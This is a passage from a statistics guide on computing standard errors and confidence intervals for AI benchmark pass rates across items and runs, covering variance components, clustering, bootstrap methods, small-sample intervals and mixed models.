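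design effect = Jρ_A + Iρ_B + (1 − ρ_A − ρ_B) = 1 + (J−1)ρ_A + (I−1)ρ_B.

Each share is also a correlation. ρ_A is the correlation between two outcomes of the same item in different runs, which have only the item's shift in common, and ρ_B is the correlation between two outcomes of different items in the same run. Each outcome shares its item with J−1 others and its run with I−1 others, so the design effect multiplies ρ_A by J−1 and ρ_B by I−1. A tiny run share can therefore matter on a long benchmark. With 2,000 items, a ρ_B of 0.001 adds about 2 to the design effect.

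If the target is the fixed benchmark, the item variance drops out and the design effect becomes

1 − ρ_A + (I−1)ρ_B.

The naive standard error is too large when ρ_A exceeds (I−1)ρ_B and too small when it is smaller. This condition does not depend on J, so extra runs cannot change which case applies.

These formulas explain why Zhou and colleagues found the pooled interval too narrow for the population of problems and too wide for the fixed set. With five attempts per problem, ρ_A = 0.75 and no run effect, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 for the population and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for the fixed set. The correct standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so the naive one is half the correct value for the population and double it for the fixed set.

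### An example with 200 items and ten runs

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and ten runs, with μ = 0.6, σ²_A = 0.15, σ²_B = 0.0004 and σ²_E = 0.0896. The three variances add up to μ(1 − μ) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, as they must for pass/fail scores. The standard deviation between items, σ_A, is 39 percentage points, so many items nearly always pass and many nearly always fail. The standard deviation between runs, σ_B, is only 2 points.

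The naive standard error is √(0.24/2,000), or 1.10 points. If the items and runs are both samples, the correct variance is

0.15/200 + 0.0004/10 + 0.0896/2,000 = 0.000750 + 0.000040 + 0.000045 = 0.000835,

and the standard error is 2.89 points. The shares are ρ_A = 0.625 and ρ_B = 0.0017, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.625 + 199 × 0.0017, or 6.96. The 2,000 outcomes are as informative about the item population as 287 independent ones. Fewer than half a percent of all pairs of outcomes share an item, yet those pairs account for 81% of the variance.

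Thirty more runs would halve the naive standard error to 0.55 points, but the correct one would fall only from 2.89 to 2.78. No number of runs could bring it below √(0.15/200), or 2.74 points. More runs therefore make the naive formula less accurate, because each one adds 200 outcomes to N but no new questions.

If the 200 items are the whole target and only the runs are a sample, the item term drops out. The variance is then 0.000040 + 0.000045, and the standard error is 0.92 points. The naive figure of 1.10 is slightly too large because it includes the item variance, though leaving out the run effect partly offsets this. With the item variance and the total held constant, the two errors would cancel exactly at a run standard deviation of 2.7 points. At 4 points the correct figure would be 1.43, so the naive one would be too small even for a fixed benchmark. On a longer benchmark, the errors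 cancel at a smaller run standard deviation, about 0.9 points with 2,000 items.

### A single run

Many published scores come from one run. With J = 1, the naive standard error for the same benchmark is √(0.24/200), or 3.46 points. If there is no run effect, so that the residual variance is 0.09, the correct standard error for the item population is √(0.15/200 + 0.09/200), which is also 3.46 points. The two agree because each randomly chosen item is answered only once, so the 200 outcomes are independent and each passes with probability μ.

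With the run effect of the example, the correct standard error is √(0.15/200 + 0.0004 + 0.0896/200), or 4.00 points. An analyst cannot detect this gap from a single run, because the run effect shifts all 200 outcomes together and there is no other run for comparison. A strong run of an average model would look the same as an average run of a better model. Evidence of a run effect must come from other data, such as repeated runs of a similar model. The gap matters only to those who want to generalize over runs.

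For the fixed benchmark without a run effect, only the residual variance remains, so the standard error is √(0.09/200), or 2.12 points. The table gives all the combinations, in percentage points.

| Runs | Target | SD of run effect | Correct SE | Naive SE | The naive SE is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Item population | 2 | 2.89 | 1.10 | Too small |
| 10 | Item population | 0 | 2.82 | 1.10 | Too small |
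| 10 | Fixed benchmark | 2 | 0.92 | 1.10 | Too large |
| 10 | Fixed benchmark | 0 | 0.67 | 1.10 | Too large |
| 1 | Item population | 2 | 4.00 | 3.46 | Too small |
| 1 | Item population | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 | Right |
| 1 | Fixed benchmark | 2 | 2.91 | 3.46 | Too large |
| 1 | Fixed benchmark | 0 | 2.12 | 3.46 | Too large |

The largest error in the table, a factor of 2.6, comes from pooling ten runs and then making a claim about the item population. This mistake is easy to make because someone who has done ten runs naturally expects a much smaller standard error.

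### Estimates from mean squares

In practice the three variances are unknown. The analyst can estimate them from mean squares, which measure how far the item averages, the run averages and the single outcomes spread. Write Ȳ for the overall pass rate, Ȳ_i for the pass rate of item i over its runs and Ȳ_j for the pass rate of run j over its items. Then

MS_A = J × [sum over items of (Ȳ_i − Ȳ)²] / (I−1),

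MS_B = I × [sum over runs of (Ȳ_j − Ȳ)²] / (J−1),

MS_E = [sum over all cells of (Y_ij − Ȳ_i − Ȳ_j + Ȳ)²] / ((I−1)(J−1)).

Items would differ in their pass rates even if they were all equally hard, because each average contains some luck. The variance between item averages is σ²_A + σ²_E/J, since every item has the same runs and their shifts cancel in the comparison. Multiplying by J gives the expected value of MS_A, and the reasoning for runs is the same. As Stanford AIMS Lab sets out, the expected values are

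- for MS_A, σ²_E + Jσ²_A
- for MS_B, σ²_E + Iσ²_B
- for MS_E, σ²_E.

Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solving gives the estimates: (MS_A − MS_E)/J for the item variance, (MS_B − MS_E)/I for the run variance and MS_E for the residual variance. This is the method of moments. When the analyst puts the estimates into the formula for the variance of the pass rate, most of the terms cancel:

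estimated Var(pass rate) = (MS_A + MS_B − MS_E)/(IJ).

In the small grid of five items and four runs, the squared deviations of the item averages sum to 0.825, so MS_A is 4 × 0.825/4 = 0.825. Those of the run averages sum to 0.08, so MS_B is 5 × 0.08/3 = 0.133. The squared deviations of all 20 outcomes from 0.60 sum to 4.8, of which items account for 3.3 and runs for 0.4. The remaining 1.1, divided by 4 × 3, gives an MS_E of 0.092. The estimated variance of the pass rate is

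(0.825 + 0.133 − 0.092)/20 = 0.0433,

and the standard error is 0.21, almost twice the binomial 0.11. The estimated run variance is (0.133 − 0.092)/5 = 0.0083, a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. That seems large, but Cochran's Q has already shown that chance could easily produce it.

For a fixed benchmark, the item variance drops out and MS_E cancels, leaving a squared standard error of MS_B/(IJ). This is the variance of the run scores divided by the number of runs, so the analyst needs only each run's headline score. If there is also no run effect, the best estimate pools the variation within items. The within-item mean square MS_W is the sum of squared deviations of outcomes from their item's average, divided by I(J−1). In the small grid it is 0.10, the same within-item variance as in the check for run effects.

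| Target | Run effect | Estimated variance of the pass rate | SE in the small grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item population | Allowed for | (MS_A + MS_B − MS_E)/(IJ) | 0.208 |
| Item population | Assumed absent | MS_A/(IJ) | 0.203 |
| Fixed benchmark | Allowed for | MS_B/(IJ) | 0.082 |
| Fixed benchmark | Assumed absent | MS_W/(IJ) | 0.071 |

With so few items and runs, an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would be too narrow even with the right formula.

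The estimates become more precise as the number of items grows. Wang tested similar estimators on simulated data with known variances and found a typical relative error of less than 25% with 100 items and less than 13% with 400. These errors are for the variance, and the relative error in the standard error is about half as large.

An analyst who wants the item variance itself, for example to predict the effect of adding runs, needs to subtract MS_E. Noise in the answers inflates the spread of the item averages, and testing more items does not help because the inflation is the same for each item. Wang demonstrated this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 1,000 answers per problem from each model as the reference. With only five answers per problem and no correction, the estimated item variance of the difference between two models was off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.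 Subtracting MS_E reduced the error to an acceptable level. The correction matters most when the item variance is small compared with the noise in the answers, as it was in that comparison.

### Averaging by item

If runs have no effect of their own, MS_B and MS_E estimate the same quantity and tend to cancel, leaving MS_A/(IJ). Its square root is the standard error we get by averaging each item over its runs and dividing the standard deviation of the I averages by √I. In the small grid, the averages are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.454, and dividing by √5 gives 0.203.

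Anthropic recommends this method in its summary of Miller's paper, for models that reason step by step before they answer. It notes that Inspect, a program for running evaluations, calculates standard errors this way when the user asks for several "epochs", or repetitions of the items. The analyst doesn't need to estimate any variance components, because the spread of the item averages already includes, in the right proportions, the error from differences in item difficulty and from the luck that remains after J answers.

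Averaging by item gives a different standard error from the binomial formula with I in place of IJ. In the 200-item example without a run effect, the correct standard error is 2.82 points. The binomial formula with N = 2,000 gives 1.10 points, which is too low because it treats answers to the same item as independent. With N = 200 it gives 3.46 points, which is too high because it treats each item as a single pass or fail and leaves out the reduction in variance from repeating it.

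Averaging by item misses a run effect, because a strong run raises all the item averages by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. In the example with a run standard deviation of 2 points, it gives a standard error of about 2.82 points instead of 2.89, a negligible error. On a benchmark of 5,000 items with the same variances and ten runs, it would give 0.56 points instead of 0.85. The item term shrinks as the benchmark grows but the run term doesn't, and beyond 3,750 items the ten runs contribute more to the variance than the items do. Averaging by item is therefore a good default for runs that differ only by sampling seed, where a shared effect is unlikely, but a poor choice for a few training seeds on a very large benchmark.

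### Negative estimates

Although a variance can't be negative, estimates of the run variance often are, because they are calculated from a difference between two mean squares, MS_B minus MS_E. If there is no run effect, MS_B falls below MS_E about 56% of the time with ten runs and about 63% of the time with three.

The usual remedy is to replace the negative estimate with zero, then use the formulas that assume no run effect: MS_A/(IJ) for the item population and MS_W/(IJ) for the fixed benchmark. For the item population, this makes the standard error only slightly larger. The only advantage of keeping the negative value is that the estimates would be correct on average over many studies.

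Suppose three runs of a fixed 200-item benchmark score 60.0%, 60.5% and 60.0%. The spread of the run scores gives a standard error of 0.17 points. If the answers are independent and the within-item variance is 0.09, the standard error is √(0.09/600), or 1.22 points. The three scores agree so closely by luck, and an interval based on their spread would be about a seventh of the proper width.

A zero estimate is weak evidence that the run effect is zero. In the example with 200 items and ten runs, the true standard deviation between runs is 2 points, but the estimate would still be negative about one time in seven. When there is good reason to expect a run effect, as with training seeds, a cautious analyst can replace the zero with a run variance from earlier work on similar models. An estimate far below zero suggests that the outcomes within a run offset one another, as they would if a grader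 passed a fixed share of the answers in each run. The analyst should find out why before reporting any standard error.

Negative estimates of the item variance are rare because benchmark items nearly always differ in difficulty. They can occur when a model guesses on a multiple-choice test and every item has the same chance of a pass. It is again sensible to replace a negative estimate with zero. If the item and run variances are both zero, the outcomes are independent and the binomial formula is correct.

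### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang measured how much "prediction noise" and "data noise" each contribute to the variance in benchmark results. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. For runs that differ by sampling seed, Wang's data variance is the item variance σ²_A and the prediction variance is the residual variance σ²_E. Wang's total noise for a single model is the standard error for one answer per item. With pass/fail scores and no run effect, it equals the binomial standard error of a single run.

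Wang's website gives typical standard errors for 150 models on two software-engineering benchmarks. Subtracting the squared data noise from the squared total noise and taking the square root gives the prediction noise. Standard errors in the table are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items | Total noise | Data noise | Implied prediction noise | Items' share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
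| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 67% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 66% |

Items account for about two-thirds of the variance, close to the 62.5% in the 200-item example. For SWE-bench Verified, the figures imply a within-item variance of about 0.08, similar to that of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times each. Ten runs of a typical model would reduce the standard error for the population of software problems from 2.2 to about 1.8 points, and further runs would barely reduce it. The standard error for the 500 problems alone would fall from 1.3 to 0.4 points. Wang notes that SWE-bench contains groups of related questions and that the figures don't correct for them, so the standard errors for the population are probably somewhat larger.

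When only a pass rate is available, a rough rule can replace the missing item results. Wang found that items' pass probabilities closely follow a Beta(p, 1−p) distribution, where p is the overall pass rate. This distribution puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. Its variance is p(1−p)/2, so items account for half of the total variance and the residual for the other half. With ρ_A = 0.5 and no run effect, the correct standard error for the item population is √((J+1)/2) times the naive one, or 1.7 times for five runs. For the fixed benchmark, it is 0.71 times the naive one for any number of runs.

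Wang's example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fits this rule. If the analyst treats two models' results as unrelated and the pass rate is 50%, averaging many answers to each problem reduces the standard error of the gap between the models from 6 to 4 points. Halving the variance would divide the standard error by 1.4, which agrees with those figures after rounding.

The rule probably understates the items' share for a strong model. Wang fitted the distribution to the combined answers of models with similar pass rates, which averages out cases where one model always solves a problem and another never does. Wang also found that better models have more items with pass rates near 0 or 1, which increases the items' share. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, tend to have fewer such items, so the rule may overstate the share for them. A model that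 guesses among four options has a 25% chance of passing each item, so the items' share is zero.

Sampling settings also change the balance between prediction noise and data noise. For differences between models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about reading code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. For a single model with pass/fail scores, the total variance is p(1−p), so it stays the same if the pass rate p does. Lowering the temperature therefore makes runs agree more closely, but one run is no more informative about the item population, and further runs have less noise to average out.

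In the extreme case, a model gives identical answers in every run, so ρ_A is 1 and the design effect is J. Wang found that some Llama models behaved almost deterministically, probably because of faulty settings. For ten identical runs of the 200-item benchmark, the naive standard error would be 1.10 points, but the correct one for the item population would still be 3.46.

Wang's two kinds of noise do not include run variance. The calculation assumes that answers to different questions are independent and that the score on an infinite set of questions would not vary with the seed, so σ²_B is zero. This is reasonable for sampling seeds. But Wang also counts the training seed as a possible source of prediction noise, and the assumption can fail for training seeds, as it did for the three Greek fine-tuned models. Averaging the variation within items and dividing by IJ would then count the run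 variance as σ²_B/(IJ), when it actually contributes σ²_B/J, which is I times as large.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for AI agents. Their statistical model separates an agent's ability from a task's difficulty and adds one parameter for the excess variation. This parameter greatly improved the fit on the AIME 2025 exam and on Toolathlon, a test of how well agents use software tools, but it does not show whether the excess affects whole runs or only particular tasks. A complete grid can distinguish the two because variation shared across a run raises MS_B above MS_E, while independent variation in single cells raises both equally.

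## Build the interval when items or runs are few

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed pass rate. That multiplier is right when the analyst knows the standard error, and nearly right when they estimate it from plenty of data. With only a few items or runs, the estimated standard error may be far off, and the interval will miss the true pass rate more than 5% of the time even if the formula is correct.

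### Three training seeds

If researchers train three copies of a model with different training seeds and test each on a fixed benchmark, the standard error of the average score is the standard deviation of the three scores divided by √3. That standard deviation has only two degrees of freedom, because the three deviations from the average must add up to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. The three Greek copies that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which gives an interval from 2.3 to 28 points.

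The t distribution allows for this uncertainty. It describes how far an average lies from its true value, measured in estimated standard errors, and its tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. With two degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30. The Greek copies averaged 73.8 with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the interval is 62.9 to 84.7. A multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval less than half as wide, from 68.8 to 78.7.

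The last column of the table gives the coverage, the share of repetitions in which an interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the true value.

| Runs | Degrees of freedom | t multiplier | Coverage of ±1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 2.09 | 94% |

A fourth seed makes the interval about 36% narrower, because it lowers the multiplier to 3.18 and multiplies the standard error by √(3/4). Researchers who can't run more seeds can sometimes pool variance estimates across methods. If a paper trains five methods with three seeds each, and the seeds vary about equally under every method, the average of the five variances has ten degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.23.

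The t interval still assumes that run effects are roughly normal, so it makes no allowance for an occasional collapse in training.

### Degrees of freedom for a sum of mean squares

For the item population, the estimated variance is (MS_A + MS_B − MS_E)/(IJ), and each of its three mean squares has its own degrees of freedom. Satterthwaite's approximation, from the 1940s, finds a single number for the whole combination. For normal data, a mean square with expected value m and ν degrees of freedom has a variance of 2m²/ν. Satterthwaite treated the combination as if it were one mean square and solved for the ν that gives it the right variance. In the form that Leibovici (2001), in *Satterthwaite degrees of freedom*, sets out, the answer is the squared combination divided by the sum of each squared term over its own degrees of freedom. For the grid of items and runs, that is

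df = (MS_A + MS_B − MS_E)² / [MS_A²/(I−1) + MS_B²/(J−1) + MS_E²/((I−1)(J−1))].

In the small grid of five items and four runs, the mean squares for items, runs and residual are 0.825, 0.133 and 0.092, which give 4.2 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.7. The standard error is 0.208, so the interval runs from 0.04 to 1.16. The upper end is impossible because a score can't exceed 1, but the interval should be wide, since five items provide little information about a population. The example with 200 items and ten runs has about 175 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 1.97, so the correction hardly matters.

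The degrees of freedom matter a great deal with three training seeds. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points and the 200 items vary as before. With each mean square at its expected value, the standard error is 3.8 points with 8.7 degrees of freedom, and the interval extends 8.6 points each way. With 5,000 such items, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, but the interval widens to 9.3 points each way. This is because nearly all of the standard error now comes from the three seeds, so the degrees of freedom fall to 2.2 and the multiplier rises to 3.9.

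The Satterthwaite approximation is weakest when items or runs are few. Satterthwaite warned that it may be poor when a component has few degrees of freedom, as von Davier (2024) recounts in *A Modified Satterthwaite (1941,1946) Effective Degrees of Freedom Approximation*. One reason is that the formula squares the observed mean squares, and the square of a mean square with ν degrees of freedom is too large on average by a factor of (ν+2)/ν. With three seeds, ν is 2, so the factor is also 2. *An Improved Satterthwaite Effective Degrees of Freedom Correction* (von Davier, 2025) reports that the standard formula gives too few degrees of freedom in such cases, which makes the interval too wide, and proposes a correction.

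### Clustering by item and by run

The mean-square formulas need a complete grid. Two-way clustering also handles incomplete ones, and it doesn't require the shifts to be normal or equally variable. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, a working paper that a journal published in 2011, add two clustered variances and subtract an unclustered one. Write u_ij for the outcome of item i in run j minus the overall pass rate, and N for the number of outcomes. The three parts are

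V_item = [sum over items of (the item's total of u_ij)²] / N²,

V_run = [sum over runs of (the run's total of u_ij)²] / N²,

V_0 = [sum over all outcomes of u_ij²] / N²,

and the two-way variance is V_item + V_run − V_0. The first part includes every pair of outcomes that share an item, and the second every pair that share a run. Both parts also pair each outcome with itself, so the formula subtracts V_0 to avoid counting those terms twice. For pass/fail data, V_0 is exactly the naive variance p(1−p)/N.

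In the small grid, the calculation is 0.033 + 0.005 − 0.012 = 0.026, which gives a standard error of 0.16. Clustered variances are too small when there are few clusters, so Cameron and colleagues multiply each part by G/(G−1), where G is the number of groups in that part (here 5, 4 and 20). This raises the standard error to 0.19, still below the 0.21 from mean squares.

After the correction, the first two parts equal MS_A/(IJ) and MS_B/(IJ), so the remaining gap comes from V_0. V_0 contains the whole variance of an outcome, while the mean-square formula subtracts only the residual part. This multiplies the items' contribution by about 1 − 1/J. The loss disappears as the number of runs grows, and the theory behind the method assumes many items and many runs. With three runs, however, the items' contribution is about a third too small. For 200 items, three runs and no run effect, two-way clustering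 gives a standard error of about 2.55 points, while clustering by item alone would give the correct value of 3.00.

*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) points out that in large samples the two-way variance should not be smaller than either one-way variance. It usually will be smaller on benchmarks where runs differ only in sampling seed, because the run scores vary less than the binomial formula predicts. The two-way variance can even be negative, in which case Cameron and colleagues suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors. The same remedy makes sense whenever the two-way figure is the smallest of the three.

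Analysts commonly pair two-way clustering with a t multiplier whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller of the two cluster counts. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife* warns that this method can be seriously unreliable when either count is small, so an experiment with three seeds still can't rely on it.

If the target is the fixed benchmark, the analyst should cluster by run only. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) shows that the two-way formula, unlike the one-way formula, can understate uncertainty when the population is finite.

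Mean squares are therefore the better choice for a plain pass rate from a complete grid. Two-way clustering is more useful when some outcomes are missing or the analyst fits a regression. *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (Bellio, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses it for yes-or-no outcomes in data sets with millions of rows.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

A bootstrap draws many artificial data sets from the real one, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies among them. The obvious version draws single cells of the grid at random, which treats the outcomes as independent and so reproduces the naive standard error. On the small grid it gives 0.110, the binomial figure, and more resamples will not change that.

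Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, demonstrates how badly this can fail on 100 million movie ratings from Netflix. A typical rating shares its movie with about 56,200 others, and drawing single ratings understates the movies' contribution to the variance by roughly that factor. Owen's alternative draws the rows and the columns separately. For a benchmark, the steps are:

1. Draw I items at random, with replacement, from the I items.
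2. Separately, draw J runs at random, with replacement, from the J runs.
3. Fill a new grid with the outcomes where the drawn items and runs meet. If an item comes up twice and a run three times, their shared outcome appears six times.
4. Calculate the pass rate of the new grid.
5. Repeat these steps several thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting pass rates is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

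For a fixed benchmark with a possible run effect, the analyst skips the first step and keeps every item. If the runs are nested within items, as with sampling seeds, the analyst draws whole items with all their answers to generalize to the item population, or draws answers within each item if the benchmark is fixed.

No version can be exact. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives the correct variance for crossed effects in general, even when the grid is complete. Owen's error is usually on the cautious side. On a complete grid, Owen's formula for the expected variance comes to

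(1 − 1/I) × σ²_A/I + (1 − 1/J) × σ²_B/J + (nearly 3) × σ²_E/(IJ),

where the factor of nearly 3 holds when both items and runs are numerous. The item and run terms are almost right and the residual term is about three times too large. In the example with 200 items and ten runs, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 3.01 points instead of 2.89. The overstatement is largest when the residual dominates, as it would for a model that guesses at random. The standard error could then be up to 1.7 times too large.

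Owen mentions that one could correct the pigeonhole variance by subtracting twice the naive variance. This correction suits the sparse data for which Owen developed the method. On a complete grid, it subtracts too much and would reduce the 3.01 points to 2.58.

*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid for averages and many other statistics as the numbers of rows and columns both grow. Three training seeds are too few to rely on that result. With three seeds, the bootstrap makes the run term of the variance a third too small, and the percentile interval has no equivalent of the t multiplier to widen it.

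The failure is easiest to see when the items add almost no uncertainty. With three seeds, a resample draws the lowest-scoring one all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is the lowest score and, for the same reason, the upper end is the highest. For the Greek copies, the interval would be 68.7 to 76.4. Three independent scores all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the median only 75% of the time.

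### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to language models in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. Their Multi-Bootstrap draws training seeds and test examples separately, and it can measure one training method or compare two. If each copy has several runs, such as repeated fine-tuning, the method averages over those runs before it draws the seeds.

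One of their experiments measured gender bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's tendency to link each occupation with male or female pronouns and the actual share of women in it. One set of 25 copies received some additional training on text with swapped pronouns, while another 25 trained on such text from the start. The average correlations were 0.256 and 0.192, respectively, so training on swapped pronouns from the start seemed to reduce the bias further.

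| What the bootstrap drew | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference had the opposite sign. Sellam and colleagues conclude that leaving out either source of variation can lead to overconfidence. Whether there is a difference on these 60 occupations is a legitimate question, and the first row gives strong evidence that there is. But the last row shows that the evidence for occupations in general is weak. With 25 seeds the run term is only 4% too small, so the bootstrap is much more reliable here than with three.

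### Small benchmarks

Having few items causes a separate problem, because the average of a few passes and fails is far from normally distributed. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies normal intervals for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 sets of results on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks.

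Part of the decline comes from data sets in which the model passes every question or none. The binomial standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. Under the simulation's assumptions, every number of passes from 0 to N is equally likely, so this happens in 2 of every N+1 data sets. That is 2% with 100 questions, 18% with ten and 50% with three. Coverage with ten questions therefore can't exceed 82%. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling all passes or all failures gives the same score every time.

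Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single run. One is the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

[p + z²/(2N) ± z√(p(1−p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

The other is a Bayesian interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of passes plus one and the number of fails plus one. If a model passes all 20 questions, both intervals start at about 84%, while the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%.

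Both replacements still assume independent outcomes. They suit a single run when the target is the item population, but pooling all the outcomes from repeated runs would understate uncertainty as the naive standard error does, even though the interval would have a better shape.

For grouped outcomes, Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with several questions about each reading passage. The same model fits repeated answers if each item is treated as a passage and each answer as a question. Item i has its own pass probability, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1−θ)) distribution, where θ is the overall pass rate and a smaller d means that items differ more. Wang found that this distribution describes real benchmarks well with d = 1. To fit the model, an analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from broad prior distributions, weights each pair by the probability of the data given that pair, and resamples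 the pairs according to their weights. The percentiles of θ in the resample give the interval. In the simulations, only this method had the right coverage at every size, and clustered standard errors produced intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce.

The model has no run effect, so it is suitable for sampling seeds but not for training seeds. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a similar Bayesian model for repeated answers scored by pass@K, the chance of at least one success in K attempts. They say it is unclear how best to construct a non-Bayesian interval for this score.

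For a plain pass rate, we can use a method from survey statistics: divide N by the design effect to get an effective sample size, then use that in the Wilson formula with the t multiplier in place of 1.96. In the small grid, the design effect is 3.6, so the 20 outcomes are equivalent to 5.5 independent ones. The interval becomes 0.17 to 0.92, whereas adding and subtracting 2.7 standard errors gave 0.04 to 1.16.

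Bowyer and colleagues advise against t intervals for small sets of pass/fail outcomes. When they compared two models on very few questions, the intervals were more than 100 points wide. This objection is weaker for three training seeds and hundreds of items, because each seed's score averages many outcomes. The interval is wide in that case because three seeds give little information about the variation between seeds.

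### What to report

Readers often cannot tell what an error bar means. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, observes that AI companies usually plot one standard error either side of a score, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, though people tend to think it almost certainly does. One of Arawjo's examples is an Anthropic chart with the note "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Sampling within problems keeps the problems fixed, so the bars presumably refer to the fixed benchmark. Readers have to infer this, and they can't tell from the note whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals.

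A reported interval should state:

- the target (the fixed benchmark or the item population)
- the number of items and the benchmark's version
- the number of runs
- what differs between runs, especially whether it is the sampling seed or the training seed
- the method, including the degrees of freedom if they are few
- the confidence level.

If the ten runs in the 200-item example came from ten training seeds, a complete statement might read: "The pass rate was 60.0% (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 65.7%) for the population that the 200 items represent. Ten copies of the model, trained with different seeds, each answered every item once. The interval uses crossed mean squares and a t distribution with 175 degrees of freedom." If the claim covers only these 200 items, the interval from the same data is 57.9% to 62.1%, with nine degrees of freedom.

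## Fit a logistic mixed model by penalized quasi-likelihood

For a plain pass rate from a complete grid, mean squares give the standard error without assuming a distribution for the item effects. A logistic mixed model needs more assumptions and more computing, so an analyst should have a reason to fit one.

Missing outcomes are one such reason. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy items with a pass rate of 90%, followed by 100 hard items with a pass rate of 30%, and half of the runs crash before they reach the hard items. The true pass rate is 60%, but two-thirds of the recorded outcomes are from easy items, so their plain average is about 70%. Averaging within each item first would fix this example. A mixed model also works when the gaps are irregular, because it estimates how hard each item is and how strong each run is from whatever outcomes exist. It assumes that the gaps are unrelated to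 what the missing results would have been. Ghosh and colleagues make this assumption too, and warn that it will often be false. If an agent tends to run out of time on tasks it was about to fail, the analyst should score those attempts as failures instead of leaving them out.

A mixed model can also include covariates, such as an item's topic or how much reasoning the AI model may do, and estimate their effects while accounting for dependence between outcomes. Some analysts want the item effects themselves, for example to find the hardest items or choose a shorter benchmark. If none of these reasons applies, the direct formulas are simpler and safer, although NIST's mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

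### An integral over every effect at once

The model for item i and run j is still

logit P(pass) = β + a_i + b_j,

with the intercept now written as β. The item and run effects are normally distributed, with variances σ²_A and σ²_B in log-odds.

If we knew every effect, the outcomes would be independent and the probability of the whole grid would be a simple product. Writing p_ij for the probability of a pass, each pass contributes a factor of p_ij and each failure a factor of 1 − p_ij. But the effects are unknown, so the likelihood has to average this product over all the values they could take:

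L(β, σ²_A, σ²_B) = ∫ [product of the factors for all cells] × [normal densities of all the a_i and b_j] da db.

The integral has one dimension for each item and one for each run. With item effects alone, it would split into one-dimensional integrals, because each outcome would depend on only one effect. Run effects connect the items. The effect of run 3 influences the outcome on every item, and each item also has outcomes in all the other runs, so no part of the grid is separate from the rest. For 200 items and ten runs, the integral has 210 dimensions. Evaluating it at two points per dimension would take 2²¹⁰ calculations, a number with 64 digits.

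### The steps of the algorithm

Penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL) avoids the integral. Breslow and Clayton gave the method its standard form in 1993. Ghosh and colleagues adapt a closely related algorithm that Schall published in 1991.

Penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL) uses Laplace's approximation to the integral over the random effects. The function inside the integral usually has a single peak, at the most plausible values of the effects. Laplace's method replaces the function's logarithm near that peak with a parabola of the same height and curvature. The exponential of that parabola is a normal curve, whose integral has a simple formula. PQL also ignores how the width of the peak changes with β, so it only has to find the peak, which takes a series of weighted least-squares fits.

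Ghosh and colleagues start with β and all the effects at zero and both variances at one. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Calculate the fitted probability p̂_ij of each cell from the current values of β, a_i and b_j.
2. Calculate a working response, z_ij = β + a_i + b_j + (Y_ij − p̂_ij)/(p̂_ij(1 − p̂_ij)). This converts the gap between the outcome and its fitted probability into log-odds.
3. Give each cell the weight w_ij = p̂_ij(1 − p̂_ij).
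4. Choose new values of β, a_i and b_j to minimize Σ w_ij(z_ij − β − a_i − b_j)² + Σ a_i²/σ²_A + Σ b_j²/σ²_B.
5. Update the two variances from the new effects.

The iterations stop when the fitted values no longer change.

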